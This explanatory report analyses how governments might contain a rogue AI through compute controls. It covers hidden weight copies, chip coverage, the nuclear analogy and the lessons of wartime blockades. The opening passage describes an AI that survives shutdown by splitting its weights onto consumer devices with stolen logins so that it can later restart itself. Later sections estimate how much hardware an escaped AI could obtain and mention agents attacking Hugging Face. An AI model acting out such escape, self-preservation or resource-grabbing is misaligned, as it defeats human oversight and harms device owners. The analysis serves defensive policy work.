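In one example, an AI prepares for a shutdown by dividing its weights into pieces and hiding them on home computers and other consumer devices. It also leaves a small program that has the logins for those devices and monitors the news. When reports suggest that authorities are relaxing the restrictions, the program reassembles the model and starts it with instructions the AI wrote in advance. The model would run very slowly across so many devices, but it could use its first days to find better hardware.

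Hidden copies of the model would be hard to find. A 500 GB model could be split into 1 GB pieces across 500 devices, and few owners would notice a missing gigabyte. If the AI hid ten complete copies and investigators had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they would have only a 35% chance of finding all ten. To be 95% sure of finding them all, they would need a 99.5% chance for each copy, and in reality they wouldn't know how many copies there were.

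Compute controls could be most useful at this stage, because a hidden copy needs chips to run. If authorities have already switched off the data centers, they can let owners restart them one at a time after an inspection. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers restart in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnostic work until someone has checked the systems. These measures wouldn't cover home computers, so the AI might still find enough hardware to run slowly.

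The only sure methods Gruetzemacher describes are to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the networks and computers altogether. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, replacing the 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of that year would cost about $500 billion, though newer chips are cheaper for the same speed. Cumulative sales of AI chips have been growing 2.6-fold a year, so factories working at their current pace would need about a year to replace every AI chip ever sold. That estimate excludes phones, home computers and network equipment, and the shutdown might have stopped the factories as well.

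Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would go that far unless the incident had brought humanity close to extinction. The AI would probably stay quiet, and people would want their networks back. Losing digital infrastructure for only a few days could cause severe shortages, and each further day of searching would add to the damage. He therefore wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a long shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect it to be survivable.

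## How much of the world's computing power would the rules have to cover?

Coverage alone can't keep a rogue AI from getting a few thousand chips. Rules adopted by the United States, China and the European Union together might cover about 95% of the world's AI compute. The other 5% would still be roughly a thousand times the compute an AI needs to do as much thinking as the combined staff of the frontier AI companies. But an AI can't simply take all of those chips, because their owners use and guard them. So the number of chips outside the rules matters less than how easily an AI can get them.

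### Where the chips are

Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the chip to its memory, so Epoch AI could use customs records to trace where the chips went. It estimated that the United States has 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 and China has about 10%. The American share is growing and reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip elsewhere is about twice as fast as the average chip in China.

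Estimates of China's share differ mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including those China made | About 10% |
| Known AI clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% |
| Chips in China plus chips that Chinese users rent abroad | About 14% |

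The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips, about 3% of the world total, brings that figure close to the one in the second row. The last row comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The article describes two separate calculations that both came to about 2.8 million H100e, but ChinaTalk claims only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

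There is less data on the rest of the world. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and all other countries 5%. The Gulf states share that last 5% with Britain, Japan, India and others, and India alone has 1.6%, according to the Indian news site ABP Live, so the Gulf states probably had a few percent at most. The combined share of all countries except the United States and China could be nearly twice what MUFG shows, because the customs data leave 18% for them.

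That share may also grow. The *Compute Forecast* of the Europe 2031 scenario assumes that by 2031 Europe will have 5% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and other countries outside the United States 11%. Large projects planned outside the United States and Europe already total almost 24 GW.

Countries with few chips can still matter. In 2024 Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the University of Oxford sorted countries by the AI chips that the largest cloud companies rent out there. Some countries had chips suited to training, others mainly had chips suited to inference, and many had none. An agreement among the countries that train frontier models could miss those with mainly inference chips, where an escaped AI could run copies of itself.

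Location is only one way to decide whose law applies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely, so their users may be in another country. Their owners may be too, since the large American companies often build data centers abroad. American law could bind the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute wherever their chips are. Google alone owns about a quarter, the equivalent of around 5 million H100s. The Chinese companies own 5%, which leaves about 24%, or the equivalent of nearly 5 million H100s. The owners of this remainder range from SpaceXAI to small cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts many of them in a category called "Other".

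### Which rules exist

In late 2026, no major jurisdiction had all four controls, and none had a compute cap. In the table, "none" means no known public rule written for AI chips or AI models.

| Jurisdiction | Chip tracking | Identity checks by cloud providers | Data-center security | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed, and close to passing in December | Proposed in 2024 but not adopted; export rules press some foreign data centers to check customers | California makes large developers publish how they protect their weights | None; 10²⁶ FLOP triggers duties in California |
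| European Union | None | None | In law for models presumed to pose a systemic risk | None; 10²⁵ FLOP triggers duties |
| China | None | General real-name rules for online services | General cybersecurity rules | None |
| Malaysia | Planned: data centers would disclose chip imports | None | None | None |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | None | None | Conditions attached to American export licences | None |

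Most of the entries that aren't "none" serve other purposes. China's real-name rules, for example, are meant to identify people online.

### Why a government might stay out

A country earns money from hosting data centers, and it could earn more from customers who avoid stricter countries. Even a government that wants to cooperate may not know what passes through its territory. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $37,500 per chip, the price in the smuggling deal with Russia, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 85,000 chips.

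Governments may also distrust controls that another country operates. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model available, on a Tuesday, and by Friday it was offline because a private letter from the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to it, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Other governments might reasonably ask what Washington could do if it controlled a licence that every chip in their country needed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants several countries to audit verification hardware together to check it for secret backdoors. It also warns that basic information, such as the number and location of chips, could reveal military secrets.

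Rivalry makes it especially hard for China to join. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) describes Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative that coordinates chip supplies among allies. These plans may help win a race, but China would have little reason to open its data centers to a group formed to outpace it.

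A government might even want the rogue AI for itself. A state with weak models of its own could see an escaped frontier model as a way to catch up, and might offer it chips in exchange for work. The state would be taking a huge risk, because the AI had already escaped more capable operators, but a government losing a war might accept that.

### What 5% of the world's chips could do

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union all adopt the rules and enforce them perfectly. By MUFG's figures, they would cover about 95% of the world's AI compute. If *S* is the operating stock and *c* is the covered share,

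uncovered compute = *S* × (1 − *c*)

The stock operating at the end of 2025 was 16 million H100e, so this gives 800,000 H100e. The table compares that with the amounts a rogue AI might need for different purposes. The last column shows the coverage that would leave too few chips outside the rules for each purpose.

| What the AI wants to do | H100e needed | Times the uncovered chips could supply it | Coverage needed |
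|---|---|---|---|
| Run one server's worth of copies | 8 | 100,000 | 99.99995% |
| Match the thinking of the frontier companies' staff | 700 (16–12,000) | 1,100 (67–50,000) | 99.996% |
| Run the 100,000 copies of the *Rogue Replication Timeline* | 5,000–50,000 | 16–160 | 99.7–99.97% |
| Do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year | 3,200–5,300 | 150–250 | 99.97–99.98% |
| Match SpaceXAI's compute in December 2025 | 615,000 | 1.3 | 96% |

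The first four rows require more complete coverage than governments achieve with smuggled goods or money laundering. The last row is more hopeful because it assumes that a rogue AI is dangerous only when it can keep up with a frontier laboratory's experiments. In that case, 95% coverage is nearly enough, since the AI would need about three quarters of all the uncovered chips. Broad but imperfect coverage is therefore valuable if experiments limit AI research, but much less useful if an AI can do serious damage with a few hundred chips.

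The uncovered stock also grows with the total. Google's chips alone accounted for 2 million H100e of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, two and a half times the 800,000 uncovered. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, 5% of it would be 2.1 million H100e, and governments would have to raise coverage to 98% to hold the uncovered part at 800,000. If the compute needed for a given task also fell threefold that year, the uncovered 5% would be 7.8 times as useful. The uncovered share would then have to fall to about 0.6% to leave the AI no better off.

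### Uncovered chips still have owners

These figures overstate the danger, because they assume a rogue AI could freely use all 800,000 H100e. The owners bought the chips for a purpose, and most would notice if a large model took them over. A government can refuse to sign an agreement and still guard its own data centers well. An AI that rented chips at $2.50 to $4 per chip-hour would pay $18 million to $28 million a year for 800 of them, a thousandth of the total.

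The covered chips aren't perfectly safe either, since an AI could rent some under false names or steal access to others. Suppose it can get a share *l* of the covered chips and a larger share *a* of the uncovered ones. Its total is then

*S* × [*c* × *l* + (1 − *c*) × *a*]

The table uses 0.01% for the share of covered chips that the AI gets, and three different values for its share of uncovered chips. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

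| Who adopts the rules | Coverage | AI gets 0.1% of uncovered chips | AI gets 1% | AI gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 72% | 5,600 H100e | 46,000 | 450,000 |
| Everyone except China | 90% | 3,000 | 17,000 | 160,000 |
| The United States, China and the European Union | 95% | 2,300 | 9,500 | 82,000 |
| Nearly everyone | 99% | 1,700 | 3,200 | 18,000 |

At 95% coverage, uncovered chips supply more than half of the AI's total only if the AI gets a share of them more than 19 times as large as its share of the covered chips. If careful owners hold most of the uncovered chips, so that the AI gets only 0.1% of them, raising coverage from 95% to 99% cuts its total by only a quarter. Halving the share of covered chips it gets would cut the total by a third, without requiring any more countries to join. If the AI can get 10% of the uncovered chips, coverage matters far more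 than anything else. To get that many, it would probably need either a willing government or an enormous income and a rental market that doesn't check its customers.

The most useful additional members may therefore be countries with many small cloud companies and loose regulation, even if they have few chips. Adding a large country that guards its chips closely would bring more computing power under the rules but might deny less of it to the AI. China is an exception, because foreign investigators could not reach a rogue AI with accomplices there.

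### Ways to widen coverage

The countries that control the chip supply could sell new chips only to governments that adopt the rules. Withholding chips is a credible threat because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China has its own manufacturer in Huawei, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 that could fall to around 1% if China can't get foreign memory. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a country with 10% of it that could neither buy nor make chips would have about 4% after one year and 1.5% after two.

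The country would still have its old chips. The threat works best on governments that plan to buy many more, such as those in the Gulf. China has less to lose, because American rules already keep it from buying the best chips. Persuading it to join would probably require offering some of the chips that Washington now withholds.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop large training runs anywhere. An international body, perhaps modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would track chipmaking equipment, keep a registry of chips and follow each chip from owner to owner. Governments would also license chips and limit how many chips factories may make. The plan targets training above some threshold, and one figure it mentions for clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second, equals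 about 50,000 H100s. A rogue AI with 1,000 H100s would have a fiftieth of that computing power, so only the registry, the customer checks and perhaps the chip licences would affect it.

Another part of the plan, called model locking, could matter more. Chips would encrypt a model's weights before the weights left the chip, and only chips authorised by an oversight body could decrypt and run them. If an AI copied its weights to a server in a country outside the agreement, the server couldn't run them. The rules would then mainly need to cover the chips that train and run frontier models, which belong to a handful of companies, instead of every chip an escaped model might find.

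Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that model locking needs one to five years of research before it could work, and they note that it wouldn't stop the company that trained a model from misusing it. It also wouldn't stop an AI that stays on its developer's chips. An AI could also steal the keys, switch to an open-weight model, or train a smaller model on its own outputs somewhere else. But it would have to do one of these before using any chips outside the agreement, whereas today it only needs to copy a file.

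Under the lighter system the UN board describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud providers would check for this notice before renting out chips. Only certified developers from participating countries would get access. At first the system would apply only to large training runs, so a rogue AI renting a few servers would not need a certificate. The board admits that developers could evade checks on hardware location by renting chips in another country. It also mentions data centers that rival governments would build and guard together, which might suit governments that trust neither American chips nor foreign inspectors. Expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

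In September 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. The channel doesn't put any chips under common rules, but it could help during the first hours after an escape, when a warning from one government might lead the other to recheck its cloud customers before the AI has spread. This would only work if the government whose company lost control of the AI were willing to tell its main rival.

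## Is computing power the fissile material of AI?

AI chips, like uranium, are hard to make and easy to count, but controls modelled on nuclear ones would work poorly against an AI that has already escaped. Nuclear controls exist mainly to stop governments from making a bomb, and an escaped AI is more like a finished bomb that can copy itself. Unlike a bomb, however, it has the weakness of needing chips for as long as it runs.

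### The proposal to treat chips like uranium

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Producing it is the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, so governments have tried to stop the spread of these weapons mainly by controlling it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the size of an explosion. Under their plan, governments would keep records of chips, inspect sites, check chips' locations remotely and confirm that owners had destroyed worn-out chips.

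Sastry and colleagues instead compared a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant. Data goes in and a trained model comes out. In this version, the model's weights are the dangerous product, and computing power is the machinery that makes it. This analogy fits a rogue AI better, but it is less reassuring, because an AI that has its own weights already has the product.

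Other proposals copy the nuclear institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an inspection agency and an agreement on chips, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Another idea is a "compute bank", named after the fuel banks that supply reactors so that countries don't need their own enrichment plants. An international agency would run guarded data centers that customers would use remotely. This would make it harder for a rogue AI to buy large numbers of chips in secret, but if it broke into the bank, it would have access to the largest collection of chips in the world.

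### Accounting for uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons aren't moving material to military use, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency compares them with what its inspectors measure. The method, called material accountancy, uses a simple balance for each site and period:

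material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.

The IAEA judges a shortfall against a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that splits easily) in highly enriched uranium.

The unit measures how serious a loss is. Inspectors have been unable to verify the location of 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs. Nobody can convert the chips smuggled into China into a number of dangerous AIs in the same way. The amount that matters could be eight H100s or several thousand, depending on what the AI would do with them, so an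 inspector would have to decide which danger to count before knowing whether a missing server mattered.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled type of equipment | A single company for some steps |
| Large plants | Visible to satellites | Visible to satellites |
| Counting | Often by weighing or sampling, with errors | One by one, by serial number |
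| Border checks | Radiation detectors can help | Chips aren't radioactive |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls every year |
| Civilian use | Mostly uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb | The same chips that a rogue AI would use |
| Sign of danger | Enrichment level | None that inspectors can measure |
| After use | The explosion destroys it | The chip is free for the next job |

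The supplier numbers come from Sastry and colleagues, who see them as an advantage of chips over nuclear equipment. Chips are also easier to count. If a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so someone could steal a bomb's worth within the margin of error. A count of 10,000 chips has no such margin, so it would reveal one missing server.

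The comparison is weakest on the amount needed. A skilled designer can build a bomb with less than the official "significant quantity" of fissile material, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, but such savings are limited. The compute needed for a given AI ability may fall by two-thirds each year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell as fast, 25 kg today would become 100 g in five years, and Iran's missing stock would be enough for about 2,600 bombs instead of ten. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its significant quantity until it covered single servers, and perhaps gaming cards.

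Enrichment gives nuclear inspectors a physical measure that separates most civilian uses from military ones. Power reactors generally run on uranium enriched to 5% or less. Inspectors who find traces of 60% material know that somebody has enriched uranium far beyond that level, even if the operator has since moved it elsewhere. But a chip that has run a rogue AI looks the same as one that has run a customer-service chatbot. Inspectors can't tell from a model's weights whether it is dangerous either, and training compute is only a rough guide.

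Unlike warheads, model weights can also be copied. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough for a country to build one, because it still needs the fissile material. Released weights, however, let people with moderate expertise skip the expensive training.

But the comparison also understates how much control chips offer. A state that loses its centrifuges still has the bombs it already built, but a rogue AI that loses its chips stops at once, because every copy needs chips for each token it produces. Chips remain useful for years, though, so any that the AI keeps could go on running it.

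### An adversary inside the inventory

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter powerful states and to deny chips to what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small hostile states. They treat the loss of control over an AI as a separate problem. Their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, assumes that each great power could sabotage its rivals' AI projects and that this threat would keep any of them from trying to dominate the rest.

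That threat works on governments, which have territory, data centers and citizens to lose. An AI with copies at several providers might be little affected by losing one site. Deterrence could still work on whoever shelters it. A government hosting a rogue AI would have to weigh the benefits against the risk of sanctions or attack, and a company would have to weigh them against the risk of losing its supply of chips.

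Theft of plutonium reduces the closing stock, but the count of chips stays the same when an AI misuses the chips it is running on, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To have a chance of catching such misuse, inspectors would have to account for chip-hours as well as chips.

An AI could also act much faster than a state building a bomb. Nuclear inspectors measure danger partly by "breakout time", the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of material that is directly usable in a bomb within about a month. An AI that already has its weights has no breakout time left, and it could copy them to another machine in about an hour over a fast connection. Monthly inspections might help find a hidden cluster but would be far too slow to catch an escape.

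### What nonproliferation has achieved

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than officials once feared. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, thought eight more states might have them by 1973 and that the cost of acquiring them might fall two- to fivefold, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Of the eight, only China had tested a weapon by 1973, though Israel probably had some too. India and South Africa followed later, and South Africa then dismantled its bombs. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. There has never been a case of nuclear terrorism, according to Sastry and colleagues.

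Nuclear controls have also failed. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while the government worked on enrichment at secret ones. North Korea built its weapons partly through illegal procurement networks. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Iran is the current test of nuclear inspections. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its nuclear sites almost daily before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, but they have not returned to the bombed sites since. Iran told the agency last year about an enrichment plant at Isfahan but has never let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council,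 the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). The agency can count nuclear material, inspect sites and report what it finds, but enforcement is up to governments.

Small thefts have mattered less for nuclear material than they would for chips. In 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, one of the largest such seizures known, but only about a tenth of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. A rogue AI that gets a single eight-chip server already has hardware it can run on, so controls that let small amounts through can work for uranium and still fail for chips.

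It is also unclear how much of the success came from controlling material. The physicist Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that even states with modest resources could build centrifuges without much foreign help. If he is right, many states stayed non-nuclear because they didn't want the bomb badly enough, or because allies protected them. That would weaken the case for compute governance, since a rogue AI that wanted to survive would always want chips, and nobody could offer it a security guarantee it had reason to trust.

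### Critics who prefer other models

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear comparison gives governments false hope of stopping AI from spreading. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They think chips don't qualify because smugglers already move them and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones. They also think nuclear weapons are unusual because even an old, crude bomb changes a state's position in the world, while the value of an AI depends on how well it performs.

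Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies suit AI products well because AI companies, like drug companies and airlines, would follow the rules to get permission to operate. A rogue AI won't apply for permission. Standards could make its escape less likely by improving its developer's security, but they wouldn't give anyone a way to take its chips.

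Chemical weapons may be a closer comparison than fissile material. Many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial chemicals, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the inspection of these precursors as a strong model for governing chips. The same paper notes that Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none fits perfectly. Encryption and the internet are more like AI model weights, which spread by copying, than like chips.

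Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. She also argues that radical proposals from the 1940s make similar ones for AI easier to discuss. The best known is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international body that would control raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. One of the works she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. China would probably object to a chip registry run from Washington for the same reason. The NPT came only after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other's weapons. An escaped AI would threaten both the United States and China, which might make agreement easier, but no AI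 disaster comparable to Hiroshima has convinced their leaders of the danger.

### Lessons that still apply

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the IAEA to seek wider powers. States that accept the Additional Protocol of 1997 give inspectors more information and access to more places, including some undeclared ones. Inspectors of AI chips would need such powers from the start, because even a perfect count of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared server in a warehouse.

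The kind of physical protection used for nuclear material is also relevant to AI, but more for model weights than for chips. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. The spies got designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Someone who steals weights gets the finished model, so weights need better protection than bomb designs had.

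Compute governance could borrow a third idea, the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without a code. A chip could similarly be locked to run only approved models, and the lock would work even if the chip's owner were dishonest or didn't know about the AI. Jeffrey Ding, another author in Hatz's review, found that countries share complex nuclear safety technology only when they trust each other, since cooperation can expose sensitive information. Sharing chip locks would probably be difficult for the same reason.

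Military strikes on Iran have followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. If a government expected an attack or a ban on chip imports after admitting that an AI had escaped, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet during the hours when a warning would be most useful. An agreement on AI could promise help and no penalty to any country that reports an escape quickly.

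## What do blockades and sanctions show about adversaries that adapt?

Cutting off something an adversary needs usually sets it back by months or a few years, because it finds substitutes, rebuilds or makes do with less. Blockades and sanctions have worked best when the target had few substitutes and small stocks, and when the attacker cut the supply quickly, almost completely, and again after every repair. A rogue AI on rented chips would be vulnerable in some of these ways, since it can't store computing power or make chips. But it could adapt much faster than a country, and its servers would be harder to find than a factory.

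### Nitrates, 1914–1918

Germany entered the First World War dependent on Chilean saltpetre, a natural nitrate from which explosives makers produced most of their nitric acid. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) reports that Germany consumed 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, 116,000 of them from Chile and 92,000 from gas works. Only 4,000 tons came from the new Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air.

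After the Royal Navy sank a German squadron off the Falkland Islands on 8 December 1914, Germany could no longer import saltpetre directly. Its share of Chile's exports fell from 33% in 1913 to zero from 1915 to 1918, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The German army had captured over 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, about ten days of peacetime imports.

This nearly complete cutoff failed because a substitute already existed. The chemical company BASF had opened a Haber-Bosch factory at Oppau in September 1913, fifteen months before the cutoff, and chemists had a workable if imperfect way to turn ammonia into nitric acid. With a government subsidy, BASF was producing concentrated nitric acid this way by May 1915. It built a second ammonia works, at Leuna, in eleven months. Output rose from 20 tons of ammonia a day in 1913 to 650 at the end of the war,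 doubling about once a year. At the final rate, the two works supplied about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, far more than Chile had supplied. 1914-1918-online repeats a claim that without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have lost the war by 1915 for lack of munitions.

### Ball bearings and oil, 1943–1945

In 1943 American planners looked for a product that German industry couldn't do without, and chose ball bearings. About half of them came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. According to the official American survey of the bombing, reprinted in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August, and by September the town's output had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. But the Americans lost 36 bombers in that raid and 62 of 228 in another on 14 October, and they didn't return for four months.

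During the pause, the Germans put one official in charge with unlimited priority for workers and materials, spread production over more sites, drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. The bombs had also damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside. By the autumn of 1944 bearing production was back to its old level, and the survey found no evidence that the bombing had measurably affected essential war production.

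By contrast, the campaign against oil, which began in May 1944, cut the total output of Germany's synthetic fuel plants from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September, a drop of 95%. Thirteen of these plants, along with three smaller ones, made all of Germany's aviation gasoline. The largest was Leuna, which BASF had built to beat the nitrate blockade. The Germans repaired the plants as energetically as they had repaired Schweinfurt, using up to 350,000 workers, but the bombers kept coming back.

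| Attacks on Leuna in 1944 | Time until it restarted | Highest output before the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 6 days | 75% of capacity |
| 7 July | 2 days | 53% |
| 20 July | 3 days or less | 35% |
| Seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | 11 weeks after the first of them | 28%, despite a small raid in November |

The Leuna synthetic fuel plant averaged 9% of capacity over the whole campaign. To keep it there, the Allies made 22 attacks and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, 50% more than they dropped on the entire ball-bearing industry. The fuel plants were too large and complex to disperse easily, and Germany's fuel stocks were practically gone within six months. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to stop the Russians at the Vistula, but the tanks had no fuel and the Russians overran them.

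### Why substitutes usually turn up

The economist Mancur Olson explained these results in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), which examined how Britain avoided famine in three major wars even though it imported so much of its food. According to a VoxEU column on the Second World War, Britain had relied on foreign sources for nearly two thirds of its calories, and by 1942 food imports were running at half the rate of the war's first nine months. Yet calorie consumption per person stayed almost constant.

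Olson argued that no good is essential in all its uses. A rich country uses food partly to survive and partly for pleasure, and in a shortage it gives up the least important uses first. Germany did much the same with ball bearings, since many of its machines had them where plain bearings would have worked. Planners who assumed that every tank needed a fixed number of ball bearings therefore overestimated the damage.

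He also accepted that substitution has limits. It fails when a country is too poor to have many inessential uses to give up, or when too little of the good remains even for essential uses. German oil in 1944 was his example of the second case.

Olson's argument applies to particular chips and particular uses of computing power, but not to chips as a whole, since no AI can run without them. Suppose an AI has 100 servers and loses half of them. It would shut down its least useful copies and give some routine work to a smaller model, so it would lose less than half of what it valued. An AI with one server left would have almost no low-value work to cut. Controls may therefore do little harm to an AI until they take nearly all of its chips.

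The political scientist Robert Pape studied a different question, whether this kind of pressure makes governments give in. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he argued that bombing can force concessions when it ruins the enemy's military strategy, but rarely when it only makes civilians suffer. In a 1997 article, he reviewed a well-known list of 40 claimed successes for economic sanctions and accepted only five.

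Pape's result is less discouraging for compute governance than it may seem, because the goal doesn't require a rogue AI to make concessions. The oil raids didn't persuade Hitler to negotiate either, but they stopped his tanks. The relevant measure is how much the target could still do, and some campaigns that failed as coercion reduced that considerably.

### American chip controls on China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Because the restrictions came in stages, Chinese companies had time to prepare. Before the memory rule took effect, they had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had also collected 2.9 million processor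 dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to an estimate in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

These stocks, some smuggling and growing domestic production let Huawei ship about 500,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, of which only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total probably use slower, ordinary memory. Huawei designed those chips for reading prompts, which depends less on memory speed, and saves its HBM for chips that also write answers. Olson described this kind of substitution, in which the scarce good goes to the uses that need it most.

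But the 1.5 million chips equal only 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out this year. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck has already shifted from the capacity of SMIC, Huawei's Chinese chip manufacturer, to memory, and by 2028 the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more.

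Chinese developers also learned to use less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with the first export rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to work around the slow connections. The company reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek still needed Nvidia's chips. It tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

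Export controls on chips seem to have limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but its companies make many of the leading open-weight models. A chip shortage might similarly reduce the number of copies a rogue AI could run long before it made each copy less capable.

### Botnets and ransomware

Botnet takedowns are probably the closest precedent for hunting a rogue AI. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Like a rogue AI, it runs on other people's machines, and someone can restart it from a saved copy of the software.

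| Target | Date of the takedown | Time until recovery | What it came back with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Kept operating | New features and new ways to spread |
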